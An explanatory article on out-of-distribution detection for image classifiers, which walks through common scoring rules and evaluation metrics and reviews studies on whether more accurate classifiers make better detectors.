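# Limits of higher model accuracy as a route to anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

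## What does it mean to detect an unfamiliar input, and how is it measured?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. It matters when people act on the model's output. An autonomous car should slow down or hand over control when it meets an object that was absent from its training footage, and a medical classifier should pass an unfamiliar scan to a doctor. Statisticians have worked on the related problem of anomaly detection for decades, but the deep-learning version is recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Many of the methods since then use the outputs of an ordinary classifier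 to judge whether an input is unfamiliar, so it is natural to hope that a better classifier will also give a better detector.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that is then shown an airplane. The network has only two outputs, cat and dog, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. It has no output for "neither", so it labels the airplane a cat or a dog, possibly with high confidence. A detector is an extra component that should flag the input before anyone relies on that label.

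### Familiar, shifted and new

The classifier in this example is the base model, meaning the trained model whose outputs or internal features the detector uses. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which for a classifier implies the same set of classes. Here they are new photographs of cats and dogs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution. In most experiments, they are images of a class outside the label set, like the airplane. ID accuracy, also called closed-set accuracy, is the share of ID test inputs that the base model classifies correctly.

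Researchers worked on OOD detection for years without a formal definition of OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, proposed that a distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. This region consists of input-label pairs, not inputs alone. A photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals because the pairing of that photograph with the label "car" has zero probability in that dataset.

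Distributions can differ in two ways that call for opposite responses. A semantic shift changes what the image shows, as when a new class appears. A covariate shift changes how the image looks but not its correct label, as with fog, blur, a new camera, or a different hospital's scanner. A good classifier should still label a blurry photo of a dog as a dog.

"Anomaly" is a looser term for any input that differs markedly from the normal data. It may be OOD or a rare ID case, such as a hairless cat. Usage varies between subfields. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, describes anomaly detection as treating all normal data as one group, so a "not-hotdog" detector need not tell French hotdogs from American ones. An OOD detector for a classifier has to work alongside a model that sorts ID inputs into their classes.

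OOD inputs also differ in difficulty, from near-OOD inputs that closely resemble the training classes to far-OOD inputs that plainly do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, classed test sets as near-OOD if they had only a semantic shift and as far-OOD if they also had an obvious covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, the near-OOD images show other everyday objects and the far-OOD images include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The distinction is harder to draw for ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes cover much of the visual world. Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so the finding that near-OOD is harder on ImageNet is partly a result of the sorting.

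### From an image to a decision

A post-hoc detector is a scoring rule applied to a finished model without retraining it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) points out that such detectors are popular because they do not change the base model's accuracy and need no OOD examples in advance.

ResNet-18, a common small image network, turns the pixels of an image x into 512 numbers, the features h. Its last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits z. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities. Ordinary classification simply picks the most probable class. A detector also computes a single familiarity score S(x) from the probabilities, the logits or the features. If S(x) is at least a threshold λ, the system accepts the input and uses the predicted class. Otherwise,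 it flags the input as OOD. Engineers typically choose λ so that a high share of ID data, often 95%, passes.

The oldest of the scores in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It is simply the probability of the top class:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, saw a weakness in it. With hundreds of classes, many look alike, and a perfectly familiar image can get a low MSP because the probability spreads over several similar classes. They suggested skipping the softmax and taking the maximum logit:

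maximum logit(x) = maxᵢ zᵢ

An invented example with three classes (cat, dog, rabbit) shows the difference. A clear photograph of a cat gives logits 9, 5 and 4. Their exponentials are about 8,103, 148 and 55, so MSP is 8,103 / 8,306, or 97.6%, and the maximum logit is 9. The table adds two more images.

| Invented image | Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 9, 5, 4 | 97.6% | 9 |
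| Fluffy dog that looks like a cat | 8.5, 9, 2 | 62.2% | 9 |
| Airplane | 4, 0, −1 | 97.6% | 4 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The airplane's logits are the cat's logits minus five, so the two images get the same MSP, and the airplane ranks as more familiar than the dog. The maximum logit correctly ranks the airplane as least familiar. However, these numbers were chosen to produce this result, and a real airplane could produce a logit of 9.

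The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input and use its negative as the familiarity score:

−E(x) = T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a scaling constant, here 1. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy score is a smoothed version of the maximum logit. It is 9.02 for the invented cat and 4.02 for the airplane. The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be high for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes much of the information that separates them from unfamiliar ones. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a familiar image and a picture of a house number MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score is still a standard component of detection methods. *TriScore* (2026), for example,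 uses it after subtracting each class's average logit, since some classes get large logits whatever the input.

Feature-based scores work one step earlier, on h. The best known comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They model the training features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own centre μᵢ, and with one covariance matrix C for all classes, which records how the features vary around those centres. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

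Mahalanobis score(x) = −minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

The factor C⁻¹ makes a given step count for less in directions where the training features vary widely anyway.

Real features need not form Gaussian clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on them and found that they did not. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It rescales every feature vector to length one, u = h / ‖h‖, and measures the distance from the new image to its k-th closest training image, u₍ₖ₎:

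nearest-neighbour score(x) = −‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

For CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images, they used k = 50.

### Counting pairs

Raising the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ID ones, so the error rate at one threshold can be a poor guide to how good a score is. The usual measure is therefore AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold falls. More simply, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen OOD input, with a tie counting as half.

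AUROC = P[ S(ID input) > S(OOD input) ]

A toy set makes this concrete.

| | Familiarity scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.55 |
| Five OOD inputs | 0.82, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 |

Pairing each of the five ID inputs with each of the five OOD inputs gives 25 pairs. The top three ID inputs each outrank all five OOD inputs, which makes 15. The ID input at 0.80 outranks four, and the one at 0.55 outranks two. The total is 21 of 25, an AUROC of 84%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and 100% requires every ID input to outrank every OOD input. Halving or squaring all ten scores would leave the AUROC at 84%, because it depends only on their order.

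This is why a detector can work even when the classifier's confidence is far too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%, even though the noise contained no digits. But real digits mostly got higher values, so MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 90%.

FPR@95 describes a single operating point, the threshold at which 95% of ID inputs pass. It is the share of OOD inputs that also pass at that threshold, so lower is better. In the toy set, passing four of the five ID inputs would give only 80%, so all five must pass and the threshold falls to 0.55. The OOD inputs at 0.82, 0.70 and 0.60 also pass, for an FPR@95 of 60%. Most of that error comes from the one ID input at 0.55. If it scored 0.75 instead, AUROC would rise from 84% to 92%, and FPR@95 would drop from 60% to 20%.

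FPR@95 and AUROC can also disagree in published results. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on one CIFAR-10 network, average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, but average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, FPR@95 improved while AUROC got worse. A claim that one detector beats another therefore needs to include the metric.

An FPR@95 figure may also need a note on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the toy set, this gives 40%, while the usual convention gives 60%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

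Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, but their frequency matters a lot to anyone running a detector. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has a respectable FPR@95 of 20%. It flags 80 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so about six in seven flags are false alarms. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC remains the standard choice for comparing base models.

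The table below gives Zhang and colleagues' benchmark results for the five scores. Each pair of columns uses a single type of network, with an in-distribution accuracy of 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet-1K.

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
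| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

No score is best on every benchmark. Nearest-neighbour distance performs best on CIFAR-10 but worse than MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet. The Mahalanobis score looked very strong in its original tests, where Lee and colleagues raised AUROC from 89.9% with MSP to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, before any further tuning. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, it is barely better than chance. Results in the near-OOD ImageNet column range from 55% to 76% even though the base model and its accuracy are fixed, so accuracy cannot be the only factor that affects detection.

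### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Much of the literature uses "out-of-distribution" for a different problem, OOD generalisation, which means classifying shifted inputs correctly. Here the model should label a blurry photo of a dog as "dog", and flagging it would be a mistake.

OOD generalisation is very closely tied to ID accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test data and on a shifted version with compatible labels. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on probit axes, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, the points fell almost exactly on a line. A straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a fresh collection of images of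 the same ten classes, and 99.6% among 219 ImageNet models tested on the comparable ImageNet-V2. Longer training, more data or different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it.

Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides whose shifted images come from a hospital absent from training, was an exception. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the shifted images. Some kinds of artificial noise also broke the pattern. The experiments are still good evidence that ID accuracy predicts "out-of-distribution performance", provided that performance means labeling inputs correctly. Every input had a correct label among the model's classes. Because the experiments included no objects from outside those classes, such as airplanes, a model could have the highest accuracy in them and still label every airplane a cat.

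The two goals can also conflict, because a detector that reacts to anything unusual will flag the blurry dog along with the airplane. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding corrupted, restyled and re-collected ImageNet pictures to the ID data, a setting they call full-spectrum detection. All the approaches they tried had significant difficulty with it.

The remaining task, failure detection, means flagging ID inputs that the model will misclassify. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied it alongside OOD detection and used MSP for both. In their tests, MSP separated a classifier's correct answers from its errors with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. But the same score can be useful for one task and misleading for the other. The invented dog that looks like a cat had an MSP of 62.2%, which is a useful warning for failure detection because the model could easily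 have misclassified the image. For OOD detection it is a false alarm, because dog is an ID class. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that MSP has remained a strong baseline for failure detection, whereas feature-based scores are aimed more at OOD inputs.

A change in training can make a model better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at predicting its own errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at separating CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits and worse at predicting its own errors. They used a different score for each task, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a single figure for "reliability"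 can hide a gain on one task and a loss on the other.

High ID accuracy usually comes with high accuracy on shifted inputs, and a model that made no ID errors would leave no failures to detect. It is uncertain whether AUROC for detecting new classes also rises towards 100% as ID accuracy does. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, reported that this detection improves with ID accuracy, and Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a widely held assumption. If it were true in general, ordinary progress in classification would shrink the problem, and nobody would need to work on detection separately.

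## Why did better classifiers seem to be better detectors?

Vaze and colleagues found that the networks with the highest ID accuracy were also the best at flagging new classes. They had initially worried that a good classifier might be a bad detector. Training pushes a network to tell its own classes apart, so one that specialised too closely in cats and dogs might respond arbitrarily to everything else.

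### Hiding some of the classes

Their experiments use a design called open-set recognition. The experimenter takes a labelled dataset, hides some of its classes, trains a network on the rest and mixes the hidden classes into the test. With CIFAR-10, for example, the network learns six classes and has to flag images of the other four. All the images come from one collection, so a detector gets little help from differences in camera or image size. The hardest of the standard tests uses TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with 20 classes for training and 180 hidden. Each result is an average over five choices of hidden classes.

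Vaze and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with three methods. The first was ordinary training, with MSP as the score. The second, ARPL, learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything outside that class, and treats an image as familiar if it is far from at least one of these points. The third adds artificial "confusing samples" to ARPL as stand-ins for unseen classes. Across all methods and datasets, ID accuracy and AUROC had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line.

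That figure is less impressive than it looks because it pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and a digit that was absent from training is easy to flag. Both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. Even if accuracy made no difference within any single dataset, detection would still rise with accuracy across the pooled points.

Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by using one set of known classes throughout. They took ready-made networks from several families, all of which classify the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and drew the unseen classes from the larger ImageNet database. This database arranges its classes in a tree, where an elephant is a mammal and a mammal is a vertebrate. They used distance in the tree to choose an Easy set of 1,000 classes far from the known ones and a Hard set of 1,000 classes close to them.

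| Correlation of ID accuracy with AUROC | Easy unseen classes | Hard unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Across all architectures | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Within the ResNet family | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The link between classification accuracy and detection performance was weaker across architectures than on the small benchmarks, but nearly perfect among ResNets. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, though its pretraining had included some of the "unseen" classes.

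### A simple baseline catches up

If higher accuracy helps detection, improving a classifier should raise its AUROC. Vaze and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet with a single architecture, using the maximum logit as the score. The table shows the main steps, and each step keeps the improvements above it. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Change to training | ID accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
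|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, simple random crops | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random alterations of the images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs, with restarts of the schedule | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Gradual warm-up of the learning rate | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class to below 100% and shares the remainder among the other classes. Across all the settings tested, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93. The researchers chose the strength of the image alterations and of the smoothing by ID accuracy alone, using images of the known classes that they had set aside. AUROC therefore improved without any tuning on the hidden classes.

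Much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods had come from comparing them with a badly trained classifier. Published comparisons had put the MSP baseline at an AUROC of 57.7% on TinyImageNet, but Vaze and colleagues traced that figure to networks trained for only 30 epochs. With the improved training and no ensemble, MSP reached 82.7% and the maximum logit 83.0%. Similar improvements raised ARPL with confusing samples from its published 78.2% to 82.5%. Averaged over six benchmarks, the retrained ARPL and the maximum logit were within 0.03 percentage points of each other.

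This is the best evidence for the link, and a practical reason to train an undertrained classifier properly before looking for a more sophisticated detector. But the table also gives reason to doubt that detection depends on accuracy alone. Moving from 100 to 200 epochs, with the new schedule, added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC, about seven times as much AUROC per point of accuracy. Label smoothing changes the targets that shape the logits, and the detector uses the logits directly, so smoothing may have affected detection by some route other than accuracy. It also did not help on the other benchmarks, where the best amount of smoothing was none.

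### The argument from calibration

Vaze and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect the link. It has five steps.

1. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Of all the images to which it gives a top probability of 70%, it should label 70% correctly. In symbols, P(predicted label = true label | confidence = p) = p for every p.
2. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This loss is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that its average is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. With unlimited data, a network at the minimum of the loss would be perfectly calibrated.
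3. A network with a lower test error is presumably closer to that minimum, so more accurate networks should be better calibrated.
4. In a well-calibrated network, low confidence is a reliable sign of a likely mistake.
5. Low confidence can also serve as the sign of a new class, so more accurate networks should be better detectors.

The last step seems plausible because any label the network gives to an unseen class is wrong. If confidence tends to be low when the network is wrong, it should also be low on unseen classes.

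However, the first four steps concern only ID data. The probability in step 1 covers images whose true label is one of the known classes, and the unlimited data in step 2 is also ID. Airplane images never contribute to the loss of a cat-and-dog classifier, so minimising that loss does not determine the classifier's confidence on airplanes. Step 5 extends the conclusion to unseen classes without giving an argument.

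Suppose a classifier gives 99% confidence to clear photographs of cats and dogs and labels 99% of them correctly, and gives 70% confidence to blurry ones and labels 70% of them correctly. It is perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs. If it also gives every airplane 99.9% confidence, its AUROC for detecting airplanes by their low confidence is 0%, because every airplane gets higher confidence than every cat or dog.

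Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, built a case of this kind with points on a plane. A linear classifier separated the known classes with 100% test accuracy. The OOD points lay far from both the ID data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier's softmax confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so the OOD points got higher MSPs than the ID points, and AUROC was 0%. Using distance to the nearest training point as the score gave an AUROC of 100% on the same data. The example is artificial and does not show how often real networks fail like this, but it does show that step 5 does not follow from the others.

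The mathematics of MSP gives another reason to doubt that calibration is what matters. A standard way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T chosen on ID data. With two classes,

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

where the gap is the larger logit minus the smaller. Changing T changes the confidences, and it can make a badly calibrated classifier much better calibrated. But an image with a larger gap still gets a higher MSP whatever the value of T. The order of the images stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

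With more classes the order can change, though in practice it may not change much. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested detectors on a dataset of 3.1 million pictures of small objects, mostly foods, falling through an industrial sorting machine. Its main networks were 93% to 96% accurate, and their confidence differed from their actual success rate by only 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points on average. Even so, MSP let through an average of 62% of the OOD inputs (FPR@95). Temperature scaling lowered this to 59% and raised average AUROC only from 81.1% to 81.6%.

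Vaze and colleagues had a second explanation, which is easier to defend because it rests on measurements of the unseen images themselves. Each logit is the product of the feature vector h and a weight vector wⱼ for the class, so the loss for an image of class c is

loss = −w_c · h + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

A longer feature vector h widens the gaps between the logits, which lowers the loss if the network classifies the image correctly and raises it if the network favours a wrong class. Training therefore tends to keep h short for images the network gets wrong. Unseen classes may behave like these difficult images and get short feature vectors too. In a CIFAR-10 network, the feature vectors of known and hidden classes started at similar lengths, but those of known classes grew much more during training. The length of h alone was a good familiarity score. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting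 Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, saw the same difference in length on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of birds.

This would explain why better training often helps, and why the maximum logit, which keeps the length of h, often beats MSP. But researchers observed this pattern in particular networks, and no theorem guarantees it. A training method could raise accuracy while shrinking the difference in length.

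### Five hundred classifiers

Vaze and colleagues noticed that their trend looked less clear at very high accuracies. They could not tell whether the link between accuracy and detection was weakening or whether AUROC was too close to 100% to show a pattern. Settling this takes many accurate networks and a test hard enough to keep their AUROC well below 100%.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, provided both. They collected 525 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers and took OOD classes from the larger ImageNet database, after removing classes that overlapped with the known ones. For each network, they averaged its MSP over 150 images of every OOD class and sorted the classes from least to most confident. They then picked 11 groups of 1,000 classes along this list, from level 0 (easiest)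 to level 10 (hardest), and measured AUROC on fresh images. Level 5 is the median difficulty for that network, so two networks at the same level may face different classes.

Some classes were hard for nearly every network. The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and every network labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. At level 10, detection was close to chance.

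Galil and colleagues compared the networks' ranking by accuracy with their ranking by AUROC, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical. From level 0 to level 8 the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.73, and accuracy predicted detection best of the factors they examined. At levels 9 and 10 accuracy no longer predicted detection. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43. A better predictor in that group was how well MSP separated a network's correct answers from its errors, with a correlation of 0.54 to 0.77.

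The drop in correlation from about 0.65 to about 0.4 is roughly what selection alone would produce, so it does not show that further accuracy had stopped helping. Selecting the most accurate networks narrows the range of accuracies, which lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is unchanged. If accuracy and AUROC followed a bell-shaped joint distribution with a correlation of 0.65, keeping only the top fifth of networks by accuracy would lower the correlation to about 0.37.

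It does, however, make accuracy a poor guide for choosing among good networks. A correlation of 0.34 to 0.43 means the accuracy ranking accounts for only 12% to 18% of the variation in the detection ranking. Forecasts for networks more accurate than those in the sample are also less reliable, because they depend most on the top networks, where scatter obscures the trend most.

The TinyImageNet table shows how much these forecasts depend on which rows are used. A straight line through all seven rows reaches an AUROC of about 91% at 100% accuracy. A line through the last three rows reaches 100% AUROC at about 93% accuracy, and beyond that it predicts impossible values above 100%. We can't tell from the data which line is better, and neither gives a reason to expect detection to become perfect at the same point as accuracy.

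Better classifiers may even be worse detectors in some comparisons. Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, reported that OOD detection improved with ID accuracy on small datasets but worsened with it on large ones. Their result is limited evidence because they compared only a few training methods, one of which uses examples of outliers during training.

### What else changes along with accuracy

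A weakness of all this evidence is that more accurate networks usually differ from less accurate ones in several other ways, any of which could be the real cause of better detection. Size is an obvious candidate. In Galil and colleagues' data, parameter count had a correlation of 0.45 with AUROC at median difficulty, rising to 0.79 among ResNets and 0.91 among vision transformers. Input image size also correlated moderately with detection. ResNets differ from one another mainly in depth, so the near-perfect correlation between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues found among them could reflect the benefits of depth just as well as those of accuracy.

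Suppose extra depth gives a network richer features, which separately improve classification and detection. Accuracy and AUROC would then rise together across the family of networks. But raising accuracy without enriching the features might not improve detection. A correlation across architectures therefore can't show whether higher accuracy causes better detection or whether both result from richer features.

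Galil and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing pairs of networks with the same architecture and training except for one ingredient. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, consistently improved detection. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show whether higher accuracy was the reason, because imitating another network's probabilities also changes the confidences that MSP uses.

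An experiment on ICONIC-444 comes closer to an intervention. Krumpl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier with seven almond-related classes on smaller and smaller portions of the training set, keeping the test data the same. They repeated this with three random seeds and averaged FPR@95 over all their detectors. As the training data shrank, accuracy fell steadily and detection got worse.

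Detection suffered most on other foods and on non-food objects such as glass and stones from the same machine. It suffered less on ordinary photographs from other datasets and on synthetic images such as noise and plain colours, where it declined noticeably only after a much larger cut. This makes sense if a network needs detailed knowledge of almonds to reject a peanut but not to reject a solid red square. It also agrees with Vaze and colleagues, who found a stronger correlation for Hard classes than for Easy ones. However, the pattern does not continue indefinitely, because accuracy failed to predict detection at Galil's two hardest levels.

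Model size cannot explain the ICONIC-444 result because the architecture was fixed. More training data improved both accuracy and detection in this experiment, but the amount of data could again have caused both changes without accuracy itself affecting detection. The experiment also lowered accuracy from about 95.5%, so it can show that a poor classifier detects poorly, but not what happens when a good one improves.

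A more direct test would keep the architecture and dataset fixed and vary accuracy by changing the training recipe. If accuracy itself is what matters, detection should improve with accuracy and be equally good in equally accurate networks, whatever their recipe. In a separate study of 56 ResNet-50 networks, Krumpl and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and detection turned slightly negative once accuracy passed that of the standard recipe.

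## Does the link hold when only the training recipe changes?

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training recipe (image alterations, loss, schedule and regularisation). Nearly all the networks that were more accurate than the standard one were worse detectors.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

All 56 networks were ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet-1K, and none was tuned for OOD detection. The baseline, trained with the architecture's original recipe, has an ID accuracy of 76.19%. Most of the others use stronger alterations of the training images, self-supervised learning (which learns features before fitting the classes), or longer and more elaborate training schedules. Fifteen belong to a series on adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause errors.

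Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of the 56 networks, using eight OOD test sets. Two sets were near-OOD and three were far-OOD. Two more, which they call extreme, contain handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The last contains synthetic images that imitate problems such as a faulty sensor. This gives 56 × 21 × 8 = 9,408 AUROC values. The correlations below use these individual values rather than one average per network.

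| Networks | Spearman correlation between ID accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|
| Up to the baseline's accuracy | 0.38 |
| From the baseline's accuracy upwards | −0.082 |
| All 56 | 0.04 |

The rise in AUROC with accuracy comes mostly from adversarial training. As the adversarial perturbations used in training get stronger, accuracy falls from about 76% to 55% and average AUROC from 89% to 71%. Within the other groups of recipes, accuracy and AUROC had no statistically significant correlation. Adversarial training also narrows the gaps between logits, which many detectors use directly, so it could harm detection independently of accuracy. A network trained on ImageNet images repainted with different textures but the same object shapes was only 60.2% accurate, but its average AUROC was 84.7%, the same as that of a modern recipe with 80.1% accuracy.

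The fall looks negligible at −0.082 because large differences between test sets and detectors hide most of the network's effect. Averaging first makes the effect clearer. Krumpl and colleagues list each network's accuracy and its average AUROC over all detectors and test sets. For the 27 networks at or above the baseline's accuracy, the two have a Spearman correlation of about −0.58. Of the 26 networks more accurate than the baseline, only two had a higher average AUROC. The 26 averaged 84.9%, against 89.1% for the baseline, although eight of those that did worse were within about a point of it.

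This does not mean that accuracy itself harms detection, because equally accurate networks can differ widely:

| Recipe | ID accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix (blends altered copies of the same image) | 77.63 | 89.7 |
| AutoAugment (image alterations chosen by a search) | 77.52 | 89.5 |
| Mixup (blends different images) | 77.55 | 84.1 |
| A3 (a short modern recipe from the timm library) | 77.45 | 79.1 |
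| SupCon (pulls features of the same class together) | 77.37 | 79.0 |

These five networks differ by at most 0.3 points in accuracy but by almost 11 points in AUROC. The most accurate networks in the study were trained with elaborate modern recipes, which account for much of the fall in AUROC. Among the baseline and the 15 networks above it whose recipes changed mainly the image alterations, the correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is only about −0.17.

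Calibration does not predict detection well either. A network trained with recipe D from timm, a widely used library of image models, is more accurate than the baseline (79.95%) and slightly better calibrated. Its confidence differs from its success rate by 3.0 points on average, against 3.6 for the baseline. Yet its average AUROC is 5.6 points lower. That average covers many detectors besides MSP, so the comparison is not a strict test of the calibration argument, but it shows that a network can be more accurate and better calibrated yet worse at detection.

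### The pairing of network and detector

Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its sources, using a standard technique called analysis of variance.

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category (near, far, extreme or synthetic) | 34.2 |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1 |
| Network alone | 9.7 |
| Detector alone | 7.1 |
| Other combinations | 17.4 |
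| Unexplained | 10.6 |

The pairing share measures how far results depart from what the network's average and the detector's average would predict. If it were zero, the best detector for one network would be the best for all. The pairing share is larger than the network and detector shares combined. Near-OOD images lower it, because most detectors perform poorly on them with every network. Without the near-OOD sets, the pairing accounts for about a third of the variation and the OOD category for about 7%.

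This also explains why the correlations across individual results are so small. Each network has only one accuracy value, so accuracy can explain at most the 9.7% of variance that comes from the network alone. Even if accuracy predicted every network's average AUROC perfectly, its Pearson correlation with the individual results could not exceed about 0.31, the square root of 0.097.

The fall beyond the baseline was largest for ReAct and SCALE, which modify the features before computing an energy score. ReAct caps unusually large features, relying on the fact that feature values in ordinary networks are steadier for ID images than for OOD ones. The fall was negligible for GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers. KLM, which compares the class probabilities with typical ones, showed no fall but ranked low overall. In the lower range, the rise was steep for MSP and modest for nearest-neighbour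 distance.

Krumpl and colleagues looked more closely at four of the networks. TorchVision 2 combines mixup and CutMix's patch-pasting with label smoothing, longer training and other techniques. The last two columns use iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as OOD inputs.

| Recipe | ID accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) | FPR@95, maximum logit (%) | FPR@95, ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
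| Baseline | 76.2 | 89.1 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 84.1 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

In these four networks, every gain in accuracy comes with worse detection. The share of OOD images that ReAct lets through rises from one in six to almost nine in ten. In the TorchVision 2 network, the feature vector h of an ImageNet test image is on average about a third as long as in the baseline. Vaze and colleagues had attributed their positive trend to the long feature vectors of known classes, but here the more accurate networks have shorter ones.

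Part of the baseline's advantage probably arises because researchers usually design and test detectors on similar networks. ASH (which prunes and rescales features), SCALE and ReAct all had their best or nearly best results on the baseline. Krumpl and colleagues re-tuned the detectors' settings to make the comparison fairer, but tuning cannot make a detector work if the new recipe has removed the pattern it relies on.

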